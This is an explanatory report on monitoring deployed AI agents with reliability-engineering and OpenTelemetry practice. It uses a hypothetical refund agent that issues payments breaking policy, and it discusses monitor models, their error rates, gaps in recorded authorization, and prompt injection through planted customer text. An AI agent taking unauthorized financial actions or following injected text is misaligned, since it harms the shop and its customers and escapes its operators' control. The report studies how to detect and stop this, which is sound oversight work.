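# Using site reliability and observability practice to monitor deployed AI agents

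## What do reliability engineers watch, and what must an overseer of an AI agent know?

Companies that use AI agents increasingly monitor them with the tools they already use for websites and other online services. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools (a database search, a payment system, a web browser) until it determines that the task is finished. The monitoring methods come from site reliability engineering (SRE), in which software engineers run large services and write programs to do most of what system administrators used to do by hand. SRE was developed to keep websites running. Whether it also lets people oversee agents depends on what reliability engineers monitor and what an overseer needs to know.

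### How reliability engineers watch a service

SRE began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss took over a production team of seven engineers. His *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's SRE book, explains that companies used to hire administrators in step with traffic, so a successful service needed an ever larger staff. Administrators also clashed with developers, because developers wanted to release changes, administrators wanted the service to stay up, and most outages follow a change. Google hired programmers to run operations and capped the time they spend on tickets, on-call duty and manual repairs at half their working hours. They spend the other half on engineering, much of it automation.

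Engineers can't watch a large service directly, so they add code, called instrumentation, that makes the service emit data about itself as it runs. This data is called telemetry, and most of it consists of metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number that changes over time, such as requests per second or the share of memory in use. A log is a series of time-stamped messages about events, such as "payment 4471 refused". A trace records the path of one request through all the programs that handle it. It consists of spans, each of which records a single operation's name, start and end times, status and further details called attributes. When a customer opens an order page, one span covers the whole request, and spans nested under it cover checking the login, fetching the order and requesting delivery information from the warehouse. If the page takes four seconds and the warehouse span accounts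 for 3.8 of them, the engineer knows to investigate the warehouse request.

The *Observability Primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common telemetry standards, defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions nobody foresaw, without knowing its inner workings. A typical alarm goes off only on a condition that somebody wrote down beforehand. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, concedes that telemetry used this way detects known types of failure, since engineers tend to add alert rules after something has gone wrong. The paper adds that software that looks for unusual readings has helped less than one might hope, because launching a feature also changes the readings.

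*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, another chapter of Google's SRE book, recommends starting with four measures, the "golden signals": latency, traffic, errors and saturation. Latency is the time a request takes. An average can hide slow requests, since a service that averages 100 milliseconds may still take five seconds to answer one request in a hundred. Traffic is the demand on the service, measured for example in requests per second. Errors are requests that fail. Some return an error code, and some break a rule the team has set, as when a page takes longer than the one second the team promised. Others return a success code with the wrong content, which only an end-to-end test will catch. Saturation is how full the service is, measured at whichever resource will run out first. It gives early warning because many systems slow down well before they reach their limit.

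Reliability engineers mostly watch for symptoms, the things a user would notice. Google wants its engineers to put far more effort into catching symptoms than causes, and to page people only for urgent problems they can act on. Engineers then use logs and traces to find the cause.

Alerts go to the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to answer them. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, engineers typically have to start work on a problem within five minutes if people use the service directly, and within 30 minutes if the service is less urgent. They judge how serious the problem is, try to restore the service, and call in colleagues or the developers if they need them. Later they write a postmortem, an account of what happened and why, customarily without blaming anyone. Google estimates that all this work takes six hours per incident on average, so an engineer can handle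 two incidents in a 12-hour shift. Problems that can wait a few days become tickets. Everything else goes into logs, which Google expects nobody to read unless something prompts them to.

### How an agent differs from a web service

A web request follows branches that programmers wrote in advance, but an agent's route through its tools is determined during the run (one task from request to finish). The software around the model sends it the instructions, the user's message and a description of each available tool. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) of how to run such systems, reports that most agents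 follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes down some reasoning before each action.

The same task may also turn out differently next time. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. One different word can lead to a different tool call, whose result influences everything that follows. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier warning from their own centre that an agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice.

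Small variations add up over a task. Suppose an agent takes eight steps and, at each one, has a 95% chance of taking its most common next action, independently of the other steps. About 66% of identical requests (0.95^8) would then follow the most common path throughout. Most of the other runs may be good, but a team that tested only the most common path has not tested the paths those runs took. Ordinary services are not wholly predictable either, since a cache may be empty or a retry may reach a different server, but programmers wrote the code for those alternatives.

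A web request normally ends within seconds, and a slow one is a bad sign. An agent's run can last for hours because the task is long or the agent is waiting for a person to reply, and a slow run may simply be a hard case. But someone who learns of a problem halfway through a long run may still be able to interrupt it.

An overseer must also know the effects of tool calls, which send emails, delete files and move money. Ordinary programs do these things too, but under conditions a programmer wrote, whereas an agent's model decides case by case. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the resulting damage a later repair can undo. They built 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they deliberately spoiled one decision, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Every change to an order left a permanent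 record, so a wrong change counted against safety even if the agent corrected it later.

Without any intervention, 25% of the runs ended with the right result and 50% were safe. Repairing failed runs after they had finished raised the share of right results to 99%, but safety stayed at 50% because the unsafe actions had already happened. When a detector could interrupt a run partway through, safety rose to 87.5%. That figure is probably too high, because the detector detected every planted fault and raised no false alarms, which would be hard to match with faults that nobody planted. The gap between 99% right results and 50% safety after repair does not depend on how good the detector was.

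### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that handles 100,000 runs a day. The agent can look up orders, read the company's refund policy, write to customers and issue refunds. Every day, 10 of its refunds break the policy. For example, one might go to a customer whose return period ended two weeks ago, and another might repeat a refund already paid on the same order. That is one run in 10,000, so 99.99% of runs contain no forbidden refund, but the shop still makes 3,650 forbidden payments a year. The staff do not know these figures at first. They have to discover that some refunds break the policy and then identify which ones.

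Watching an agent like this one differs from using AI to run operations. Wang and colleagues call the first AgentOps and the second AgenticOps. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the second at Google, where AI systems collect evidence about an alert in about two minutes, before a person looks at it. Google is also developing agents that repair outages themselves. The two activities overlap only when an operations agent itself needs an overseer.

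### What an overseer has to find out

Google sets a monitoring system two questions: what is broken, and why? Official accounts of AI monitoring ask for a good deal more. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and sorted the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, each with its own question:

- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
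- operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The golden signals belong mostly under operations, which drew a smaller share of the comments and excerpts than most other categories. Rao and colleagues judge that existing tools for releasing software and running older machine-learning systems cover only a small part of what advanced AI requires, but they do not test this claim.

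Their categories have to fit everything from chatbots to medical software. Someone responsible for a single agent with access to money needs questions that apply to both individual runs and the system, and six seem hard to do without.

| Question | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Is it working? | Do customers get correct answers, and the refunds the shop owes them, without long waits? |
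| What did it do? | Which orders did it open, which refunds did it issue, and in what sequence? |
| Did the rules allow it? | Did each refund fit the policy in force that day? |
| Why did it do it? | Did it misread the policy, lack a fact, or follow text that a customer had planted? |
| Whom did it harm? | Who lost money, and how much? |
| Can someone stop it? | Can staff block a payment in time, or switch off refunds and leave the rest running? |

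A monitoring practice serves an overseer to the extent that it answers these questions, and answers them early enough to be of use.

An overseer needs to ask separately whether an agent's action was permitted and what caused it, as the definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) show. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, though they think it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so a forbidden refund would seem to qualify. But if the agent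 issued the refund because a customer hid a command in a message, an attack called prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed and exclude it from the definition. Two otherwise identical refunds can therefore be different kinds of event, and need different remedies, because their causes differ.

The word "implicit" makes permission harder to judge. The shop's written policy may not cover a customer who collects nine small refunds in an hour, each within the rules, though any manager would forbid it. It is also unclear whether one $40 refund is "significant", and NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work.

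Harm is often visible only from outside the system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google software that groups complaints from support tickets and social media to find outages the company's telemetry missed. Complaints would help less at the shop, because a customer who receives money against the rules has no reason to write in. Usually the shop itself loses the money, but occasionally the loser may be another customer, whose refund went to the wrong person and who may not notice for weeks. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents.

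The ability to stop an agent depends partly on the other answers. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) includes observability and controllability among its criteria for handling AI incidents, because it considers ordinary incident response poorly suited to hidden reasons for decisions and to abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It warns that an organisation may otherwise fail to grasp how far an incident reaches and suspend far more than necessary. If the shop's staff know that ten refunds a day are wrong but cannot tell which ones, or what the ten have in common, the surest way to stop the errors is to switch off refunds for everybody.

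It also depends on who is able to intervene. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a later meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. The shop's staff can take the refund tool away from the agent within minutes, but if they rent the model from another company, they cannot retrain it. The company that built the model can, but it may never learn about the ten refunds.

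## What does an agent's trace contain under the OpenTelemetry conventions?

A trace can help an overseer only if it records the relevant facts about a run, and for AI agents, OpenTelemetry is deciding much of what gets recorded. The project supplies code libraries that emit traces, metrics and logs, and a protocol, OTLP, that carries the data to whichever monitoring product a company uses. Its semantic conventions fix the names and meanings of the fields. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, points out that the protocol isn't enough without these conventions, because two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still mean different things by a model call.

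A working group began writing conventions for generative AI in April 2024. The first conventions covered single calls to a language model, including which model a program called, how long the call took and how many tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write) it used. Agents, tools and workflows came later. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. Until version 1.37, instrumentation emitted a separate event for each message, and long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them hard to query. Version 1.38 added evaluation results and the details of tool calls. Version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Version 1.40 added document retrieval, and 1.41 added workflows and a count of the tokens a model spends on reasoning.

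### Spans and their fields

Each kind of operation has its own span, and six kinds matter most for agents.

| Span | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | A program sets up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_workflow` | A larger procedure, in which several agents may take part |
| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent, from the request to the final answer |
| `plan` | A step in which the agent works out what to do before acting |
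| `chat` | One call to the language model |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool |

The list of operations is still growing. In April 2026, one copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* did not list `invoke_workflow` or `plan`. Another copy from the same month included the workflow span and distinguished agents that run on a remote service from agents that run inside the calling program.

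OpenTelemetry gives every field a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill in "required" fields, and "conditionally required" ones whenever a stated condition holds. It should fill in "recommended" fields by default if the data are easy to get. It fills in "opt-in" fields only when the operator turns them on.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields for every model call, the kind of operation and the model's provider. The recorded provider can be wrong, because several companies offer their models through an interface that OpenAI designed, and the instrumentation may recognise only the interface. The instrumentation must also record an error code if the call fails, and the requested model and the conversation's identifier if it has them. The recommended fields include the call's settings, the numbers of input and output tokens,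 and the reason the model stopped writing. They also include the name of the model that replied, which can differ from the one requested. In OpenTelemetry's example values, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the reply comes from `gpt-4-0613`. That field can help an overseer check whether an agent's behaviour changed when a provider swapped in a newer model. Recording the instructions, the messages and the list of available tools is opt-in.

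An `invoke_agent` span has much the same fields, plus the agent's name, identifier and version when the software knows them. Staff can use the version to compare refunds before and after a change to the agent's instructions, as long as they update the version number with each change. A few fields, such as the operation and the requested model, should be set when a span opens so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the trace.

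An `execute_tool` span contains the tool's name, type and description, and an identifier for the call. Recording the call's inputs and result is opt-in. Companies often write the code that runs a tool themselves, and if they don't add the span to it, the trace contains a series of model calls with unexplained gaps between them.

### A forbidden refund, span by span

Suppose that a customer asks the shop's agent for a $40 refund on an order that arrived 44 days ago. The policy allows returns for 30 days. It also mentions a 60-day limit for holiday purchases, which doesn't apply to this order, but the agent applies it anyway and pays. If the shop has instrumented both the agent and its payment server, and has left the opt-in fields off, the trace looks like this:

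| Span | Starts at | Lasts | Main details on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0.0 s | 9.1 s | Agent version, conversation identifier, 12,550 input tokens, 375 output tokens |
| ├ `chat` | 0.0 s | 1.6 s | 2,100 tokens in, 60 out; stopped to call a tool |
| ├ `execute_tool get_order` | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | Tool name, call identifier |
| ├ `chat` | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 2,400 tokens in, 55 out; stopped to call a tool |
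| ├ `execute_tool read_refund_policy` | 3.3 s | 0.1 s | Tool name, call identifier |
| ├ `chat` | 3.4 s | 2.9 s | 3,900 tokens in, 140 out; stopped to call a tool |
| ├ `execute_tool issue_refund` | 6.3 s | 0.8 s | Tool name, call identifier |
| │ └ `tools/call issue_refund` | 6.4 s | 0.6 s | The payment server's own span for the same call |
| └ `chat` | 7.1 s | 2.0 s | 4,150 tokens in, 120 out; finished its answer |

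The input grows with each model call as the conversation gets longer. None of the spans contains an error. OpenTelemetry leaves the status of a successful operation unset, and this operation succeeded on the payment server.

The table shows that the agent looked up the order, opened the policy before it paid, and called the refund tool once. Nearly all the time went on model calls, so a faster payment server would hardly shorten the customer's wait. But the table doesn't include the order number, the delivery date, the amount or the text of the policy, so a refund on day 20 could produce exactly the same trace, including the token counts.

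The shop has some of the missing facts elsewhere, with the amount in its payment ledger and the delivery date in its order database. Staff could connect those records to the trace if the refund tool had been set up beforehand to also write the call identifier into the ledger.

### Recording the text

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle what the agent reads and writes. By default, instrumentation records none of it. It can instead put the text on the spans, in opt-in fields for instructions, messages, tool inputs and tool results. It can also store the text elsewhere and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data.

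The default is sensible because, as OpenTelemetry warns, the messages are likely to contain personal data. A customer's conversation with a shop may include an address, a phone number or an explanation of why a medical device didn't fit. A company's monitoring product is often open to a large engineering staff and may belong to another company.

Recording the full input and output in every `chat` span also increases the volume of data, because later calls repeat the earlier conversation. In the example, the spans would hold 12,925 tokens of text, although the last call contains the entire conversation in 4,270. At about four characters a token, that is 52 kilobytes per run, compared with 17 if only the last call's text is kept. With 100,000 runs a day, the shop would store about 5.2 gigabytes daily instead of 1.7. Both amounts are manageable, but monitoring companies commonly charge by volume,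 and a coding agent that works for hours can produce far more text.

Keeping the text in a separate store lets the shop write each conversation once and give access to fewer people, but the shop then has two sets of records to maintain. If the text store deletes after 30 days and the trace store after 90, an investigator in the third month will find references to deleted text. Even text that someone chose to record may be incomplete, because OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to filter or shorten messages.

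When text capture is on, the forbidden refund is easy to reconstruct. The result of `get_order` contains the delivery date, the result of `read_refund_policy` contains both limits, and the input to `issue_refund` contains the order number and the amount. The third model call may also include some reasoning about the holiday rule, if the provider returns it. Someone still has to read this text or build a tool to do it.

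### Following a call to a tool server

The payment server in the example is a separate program, and its span joins the same trace only because the agent's software passed along an identifier. Most systems use a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, known by its field name, `traceparent`. A value looks like this:

`00-7c1e0b5f9a3d42e68f10c4b7d2a95e36-3fa9c05d71b8e264-01`

The first digits give the version of the format. The long part after them identifies the trace, and the shorter part that follows identifies the span that made the call. The last digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace.

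On the web, this value travels in a request header. An MCP tool server on the same machine as the agent, however, may exchange messages through standard input and output, which have no headers. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions therefore put the value in the message's `_meta` field, which holds metadata. When the refund agent calls its payment tool, the agent's software opens the `execute_tool` span, writes the trace and span identifiers into `_meta`, and sends the request. The payment server's instrumentation reads them, opens a span with the same trace identifier, and names the agent's span as its parent. Both programs send their spans to the monitoring product separately, and the product combines them into one trace.

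All of this requires someone to have instrumented the payment server too. If an outside company runs the server, its spans will probably go to that company's own monitoring system, and the shop's trace will end at the 0.8-second tool call. If the outside company kept the identifier, the two companies could still use it to find the same payment in their separate records.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a library for building agents called the Agent SDK, which applies the same method to local programs. When the SDK runs inside an application that is already tracing, the agent's spans join the application's trace. The SDK can also pass the trace's identifier to every shell command the agent runs, so that any spans the command emits appear in the right place. If a command emits none, the trace contains only the outer span for the command, and staff would need operating system records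 to find out what it did.

### Metrics and evaluation results

The two main metrics for generative AI are `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, the time an operation takes, and `gen_ai.client.token.usage`, the number of tokens it uses, counted separately for input and output. Both are histograms, so the instrumentation counts how many operations fall into each range of values and discards the exact values. OpenTelemetry's suggested token ranges grow fourfold at each step. In the example, the third model call, with 3,900 input tokens, falls into the range from 1,024 to 4,096, and the fourth, with 4,150, falls into the next.

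Staff can break these figures down by operation, provider and model to see whether calls became slower or more expensive after a change. They won't find the ten forbidden refunds this way, because even if each of those ten runs used twice as many tokens as an average run, the day's total would rise by only 0.01%.

Version 1.38's evaluation event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, is more promising. It can hold the name of what was evaluated, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation, and it attaches to the span or model reply being evaluated. The verdict can come from a person, an ordinary program, or a monitor model (a language model that reads runs and flags those that look wrong). For the refund above, the event might have the name "refund policy", the label "fail" and the explanation "delivered 44 days ago, limit 30".

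The convention specifies where to record a verdict but does not cover how to reach one or how often the evaluator is right. An evaluator also needs evidence, and one working only from the default trace could not have written that explanation, because the trace contains neither number.

### Are the conventions finished?

OpenTelemetry labels its conventions by maturity, and "Development" means that names and meanings may still change. The generative-AI conventions had that label in April 2026, when OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* said that the project would extend its transition plan before marking anything as stable. The project then moved the conventions to their own repository, and sources disagree about whether they have since become stable. One trade site reported that they did in June 2026, but *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reported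 that the new repository was still marked as Development in August, with no official release as of August 21.

OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support the trade site's claim. On 1 December 2026, the conventions' old address held only a notice, *Moved*, which directs readers to the new repository and doesn't mention a stable version. The project's blog announced version 1 of several other components in the second half of 2026, but not of these conventions. The trade site may have misread the move. According to TrueFoundry, version 1.42.0 of the main conventions labels the old definitions deprecated only because they have moved. The latest dated report of the conventions' status is therefore Wang's, which is more than three months old. The conventions could have become stable since then without an announcement, but that seems unlikely.

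The status matters to an overseer because a renamed field can break a search without causing an error. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and an alert that filters on the old name will not fire on data that uses the new one. To protect existing users, OpenTelemetry says older instrumentation should keep emitting the old names by default and offer the latest version as an option. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has such an option. One company can therefore have two agents that both follow OpenTelemetry's advice but emit different names.

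The instrumentation also needs maintenance as agent frameworks change. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that covering each new framework takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### Who emits these traces

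Companies are already adopting the conventions before a stable version is released. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces to outside monitoring products from its model API, its client libraries and Managed Agents, the agents it hosts for customers. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the traces follow the generative-AI conventions and include every agent turn, model call and tool use, with timings, token counts and identifiers. The announcement lists a dozen compatible products, including Datadog, Grafana Cloud and Splunk. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that Databricks' MLflow was added in November.

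Customers can switch on tracing either in their own code, using Anthropic's client libraries, or in Anthropic's web console, in which case Anthropic's servers emit the spans. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) explains that console tracing covers tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, but leaves out tools that run in the customer's own program. Tracing through the client library does the reverse. The shop's refund tool runs in the shop's own program, so console tracing alone would produce no span for the execution of a refund. The staff can use both methods together and get a single trace.

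Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable, which is sensible if the traces contain enough to judge reliability. The console's default setting is "Metadata only", and Digital Matters recommends that agencies keep it until a client agrees in writing to send prompts and replies to a monitoring company. Under that setting, a month of the refund agent's traces would cover three million runs, 300 of which made forbidden refunds but look like the rest. A manager reviewing these traces might conclude that the agent was ready for a higher spending limit.

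Anthropic's products don't all emit the same thing. The Agent SDK has its own span names, such as `claude_code.llm_request` and `claude_code.tool`, so a search for `execute_tool` will miss its tool calls. Anthropic also documents several ways in which its data can be missing or ambiguous:

- Telemetry is off until the developer turns it on, and the text stays out until the developer turns that on separately.
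- If the monitoring product can't be reached, the agent carries on working and the SDK drops the data, by default without reporting an error.
- If something kills the process, the spans still waiting in memory disappear. By default the SDK sends them every five seconds.
- The identity on each event belongs to the credential that called Anthropic. At the shop, every refund would appear under the shop's own name unless the developers added the customer's.

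Anthropic handles text differently in its assistants for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes an audit trail that includes prompts and tool inputs and outputs and is sent to a system the customer runs. The spans leave out the text of the assistant's replies.

Monitoring companies add their own requirements. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation name on agent spans, whereas OpenTelemetry requires the first two only when they are available to the software. An agent that follows the conventions can therefore still appear incompletely in a product that supports them.

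*AgentTrace* (2026) is a proposed framework for structured logging that keeps fuller records for security and accountability as well as debugging. It records operational data (what the program did and when), cognitive data (prompts, replies and reasoning) and contextual data (the agent's dealings with outside systems such as databases and web services). Most of the cognitive data corresponds to text that OpenTelemetry treats as sensitive and leaves out by default, but *AgentTrace* treats it as basic evidence. For the refund agent, the log would already include the delivery date and the policy text, but the shop would also take on the privacy problem. The shop would still need a separate check to compare the refund with the policy.

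### What an overseer can and cannot learn from the fields

The six questions from the previous section fare very differently.

| Question | Default fields | With the text recorded | No standard field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it working? | Errors, speed, token use | Whether the answers were right, once somebody evaluates them | Whether customers received what the shop owed them |
| What did it do? | Which tools it called, when and in what order | Orders, amounts and messages | What happened inside tools that nobody instrumented |
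| Did the rules allow it? | Only a verdict that an evaluator has added | The policy text, if the agent opened it | What the agent had authority to do, and who gave it |
| Why did it do it? | Agent version, model that replied | What the agent had read, and any reasoning the provider returns | Which of these things caused the action |
| Whom did it harm? | A conversation identifier, where available | Names and complaints in the messages | Who lost money, and how much |
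| Can someone stop it? | Which steps have finished | What the agent has been trying to do | Whether anyone can still block or undo the action |

The default fields are most useful for describing the sequence of events and showing whether the agent works operationally. They are much less useful for stopping an action, partly because instrumentation normally sends a span when the operation ends. The `issue_refund` span, for example, leaves the program only after the payment has gone through. In a three-hour run, the spans for individual steps arrive as each step finishes, but the `invoke_agent` span arrives only at the end.

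The most serious gap for the shop is in recording what the agent was authorized to do. The opt-in list of tools shows what the agent could call, which may be much more than it was supposed to do. The agent had the refund tool in every run, including the ten in which it shouldn't have used it. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 lists of fields for models and agents have no field for a spending limit, the version of the policy in force, or the person who approved an action.

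Some products record part of this in their own fields. Anthropic's Agent SDK has a span for the time a tool call spends waiting for a person's permission, and an event that records whether the call went ahead. For Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic also records whether a person approved each action, a person rejected it, or it started automatically under existing permissions. At the shop, where nobody approves individual refunds, all 100,000 runs would be accurately recorded as automatic, including those with forbidden refunds.

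OpenTelemetry lets companies add their own fields, so the shop's developers could make the refund tool record the amount, the number of days since delivery, the applicable limit and the policy version on its span. A search for refunds where the days exceed the limit would find the example above within seconds, without storing any of the customer's conversation. It would still miss a customer who collects nine small refunds in an hour, because each refund is within its limit.

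## Can service-level objectives and error budgets define acceptable agent behaviour?

An operator who records what an agent did still has to decide how many mistakes to accept. Reliability engineers make that decision for ordinary services by setting a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of events that must be good over a period. The same method can work for an agent's everyday mistakes if someone can measure them, but it works badly for actions that should never happen.

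### How an objective and its budget work

An objective starts from an indicator, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends calculating as a simple ratio:

indicator = good events / total events

The objective is the lowest value the team will accept, and the error budget is what remains:

error budget = 100% − objective

If a service has a 99.9% objective and receives three million requests in four weeks, its error budget for that period is 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

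Google advises against a 100% objective. Each extra nine of reliability costs more and makes less difference to users, whose own phones and networks also fail. A team allowed no failures could never release a change. Product managers, developers and reliability engineers agree in writing what will happen when the error budget runs out. They commonly agree that developers will stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service meets its objective again.

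*Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) presents a conventional objective for the service through which developers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, use language models. At least 99.9% of calls must return without a server error (a 5XX code). In another example, 99.9% of replies must begin within half a second. Neither objective measures whether the model's output is correct, which Griffith and Furino list as a separate problem.

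The $40 refund in the previous section would have met the first objective, because none of its calls failed. A success code shows that a server handled the request, whether or not the agent should have made it.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found the same gap in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They ran simulated conversations with the agent and used an automatic check to pass or fail each one. In a batch of 100, the check failed none, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects. Typical defects in the project included placing an order the customer hadn't clearly confirmed and failing to place one the customer had.

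The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations, but the check ignored its grades. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all 220. The simulated customers made difficult requests more often than real customers would, so this count is a poor guide to how often defects occur in ordinary traffic, but the check would have missed the same defects there too.

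### Separate objectives for behaviour

Some engineers who run agents propose keeping the conventional objectives and adding separate ones for behaviour. The refund agent might have these:

| What the objective covers | Example | Who deals with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The order database and payment server answer 99.9% of calls without a server error | Platform engineers |
| Model serving | 99% of the model's replies begin within one second | The team that manages the model, or its provider |
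| Behaviour | 99% of runs give the customer the right answer and the right outcome | The people responsible for the agent's instructions and the refund policy |

With a separate budget for each row, staff can see which team needs to act. If they combined the three into one score, excellent server performance could hide a decline in the agent's behaviour.

The industry has no accepted figure for the third row. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposes a formal language for writing service agreements about agents, on the grounds that none existed and that quality had no agreed meaning for agents. Google suggests that a team with no better information start from current performance. In its example, 97.123% of requests succeeded over four weeks, so the team set the objective at 97%. If the shop set its behaviour objective this way, the objective would allow its present mistakes, including the ten forbidden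 refunds.

The shop must also decide what counts as a good run, including whether a run is good if the agent pays the right refund but tells the customer the wrong arrival date. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, point out that an agent's success is often a matter of degree, and that the acceptable level depends on how critical the application is.

Evidence about behaviour can come from users, later outcomes or graders. Evidence from users arrives soonest. tianpan.co's practitioner guide *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* suggests counting how often customers rephrase a request, abandon a conversation or end up with a human, and measuring how heavily they edit the agent's output. The guide warns that these signals only correlate with quality, and it doesn't measure how closely. At the shop, these signals would probably miss most forbidden refunds, just as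 complaints would.

Later outcomes are often more accurate, but they may arrive too late to prevent much harm. For example, the shop's accountants might discover a duplicate refund only when they reconcile the month's payments.

tianpan.co recommends having graders, the people or programs that judge individual runs, assess 1–10% of runs in the background. It also recommends keeping two error budgets, a fast one based on customers' behaviour and a slower one based on the grades. If the slow budget is overspent but the fast one is not, customers' behaviour has stopped tracking quality. Until the grades arrive, the dashboard should show "unknown" so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for a good result.

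Another method, which Google describes for data pipelines, is to insert records whose correct results are known and count how many come out right. The shop could create test customers whose refund requests the agent should refuse. The results would be easy to grade, but they would apply to real customers only if the test requests resembled theirs.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose that 1% of the shop's 100,000 runs are bad and a monitor model grades them all. It flags 90% of the bad runs, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 3% of the good runs, so its specificity, the share of good runs it passes, is 97%.

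| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good runs | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

The monitor flags 3.87% of runs as bad, nearly four times the true rate. Under a 99% objective, the agent has used exactly its budget of 1,000 bad runs, but the dashboard shows that it has used 387%. Most of the flagged runs are good, because good runs are far more common than bad ones.

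Staff can correct the figure if they know the monitor's recall and specificity. The reported rate is the share of runs that are bad and flagged, plus the share that are good and flagged:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087 / 0.87, which is 1%.

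Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. To estimate the grader's recall and specificity, people label a set of answers that the grader has also judged. The labelled set need not contain the same share of bad cases as the live data, so the shop could collect extra bad runs. But the grader's recall and specificity must be the same on both. If customers find a new trick that the monitor doesn't recognise, its recall will fall and the correction will be wrong.

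When bad runs are rare, a small error in specificity has a large effect on the estimated true rate. If the shop's staff believed the monitor's specificity was 98% instead of 97%, the formula would give a true rate of 2.1%, and if they believed it was 96%, the rate would be below zero.

Labelling more runs narrows the confidence interval, but slowly. With 1,000 labelled good runs and 100 labelled bad ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 2.2%, which is too wide to tell whether the shop met its 99% objective. To narrow the interval to ±0.5 percentage points, people would have to label about 6,400 good runs.

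*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, meaning that recall + specificity − 1 is small. With a recall of 30% and a specificity of 75%, this value is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by 20 points. If the grader flags nothing, as happened with the check on the ordering agent, the formula's estimate of the true rate cannot be above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a result provides no information about the actual number of defects.

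The forbidden refunds are too rare for this method, even with a good grader. Suppose a monitor that checks only for them has 90% recall and 97% specificity. On an average day it flags nine of the ten, along with about 3,000 permitted runs. With no forbidden refunds, it would still flag about 3,000 runs, and that number typically varies by about 54 from day to day by chance. You therefore can't tell from the daily total whether there were ten forbidden refunds or none.

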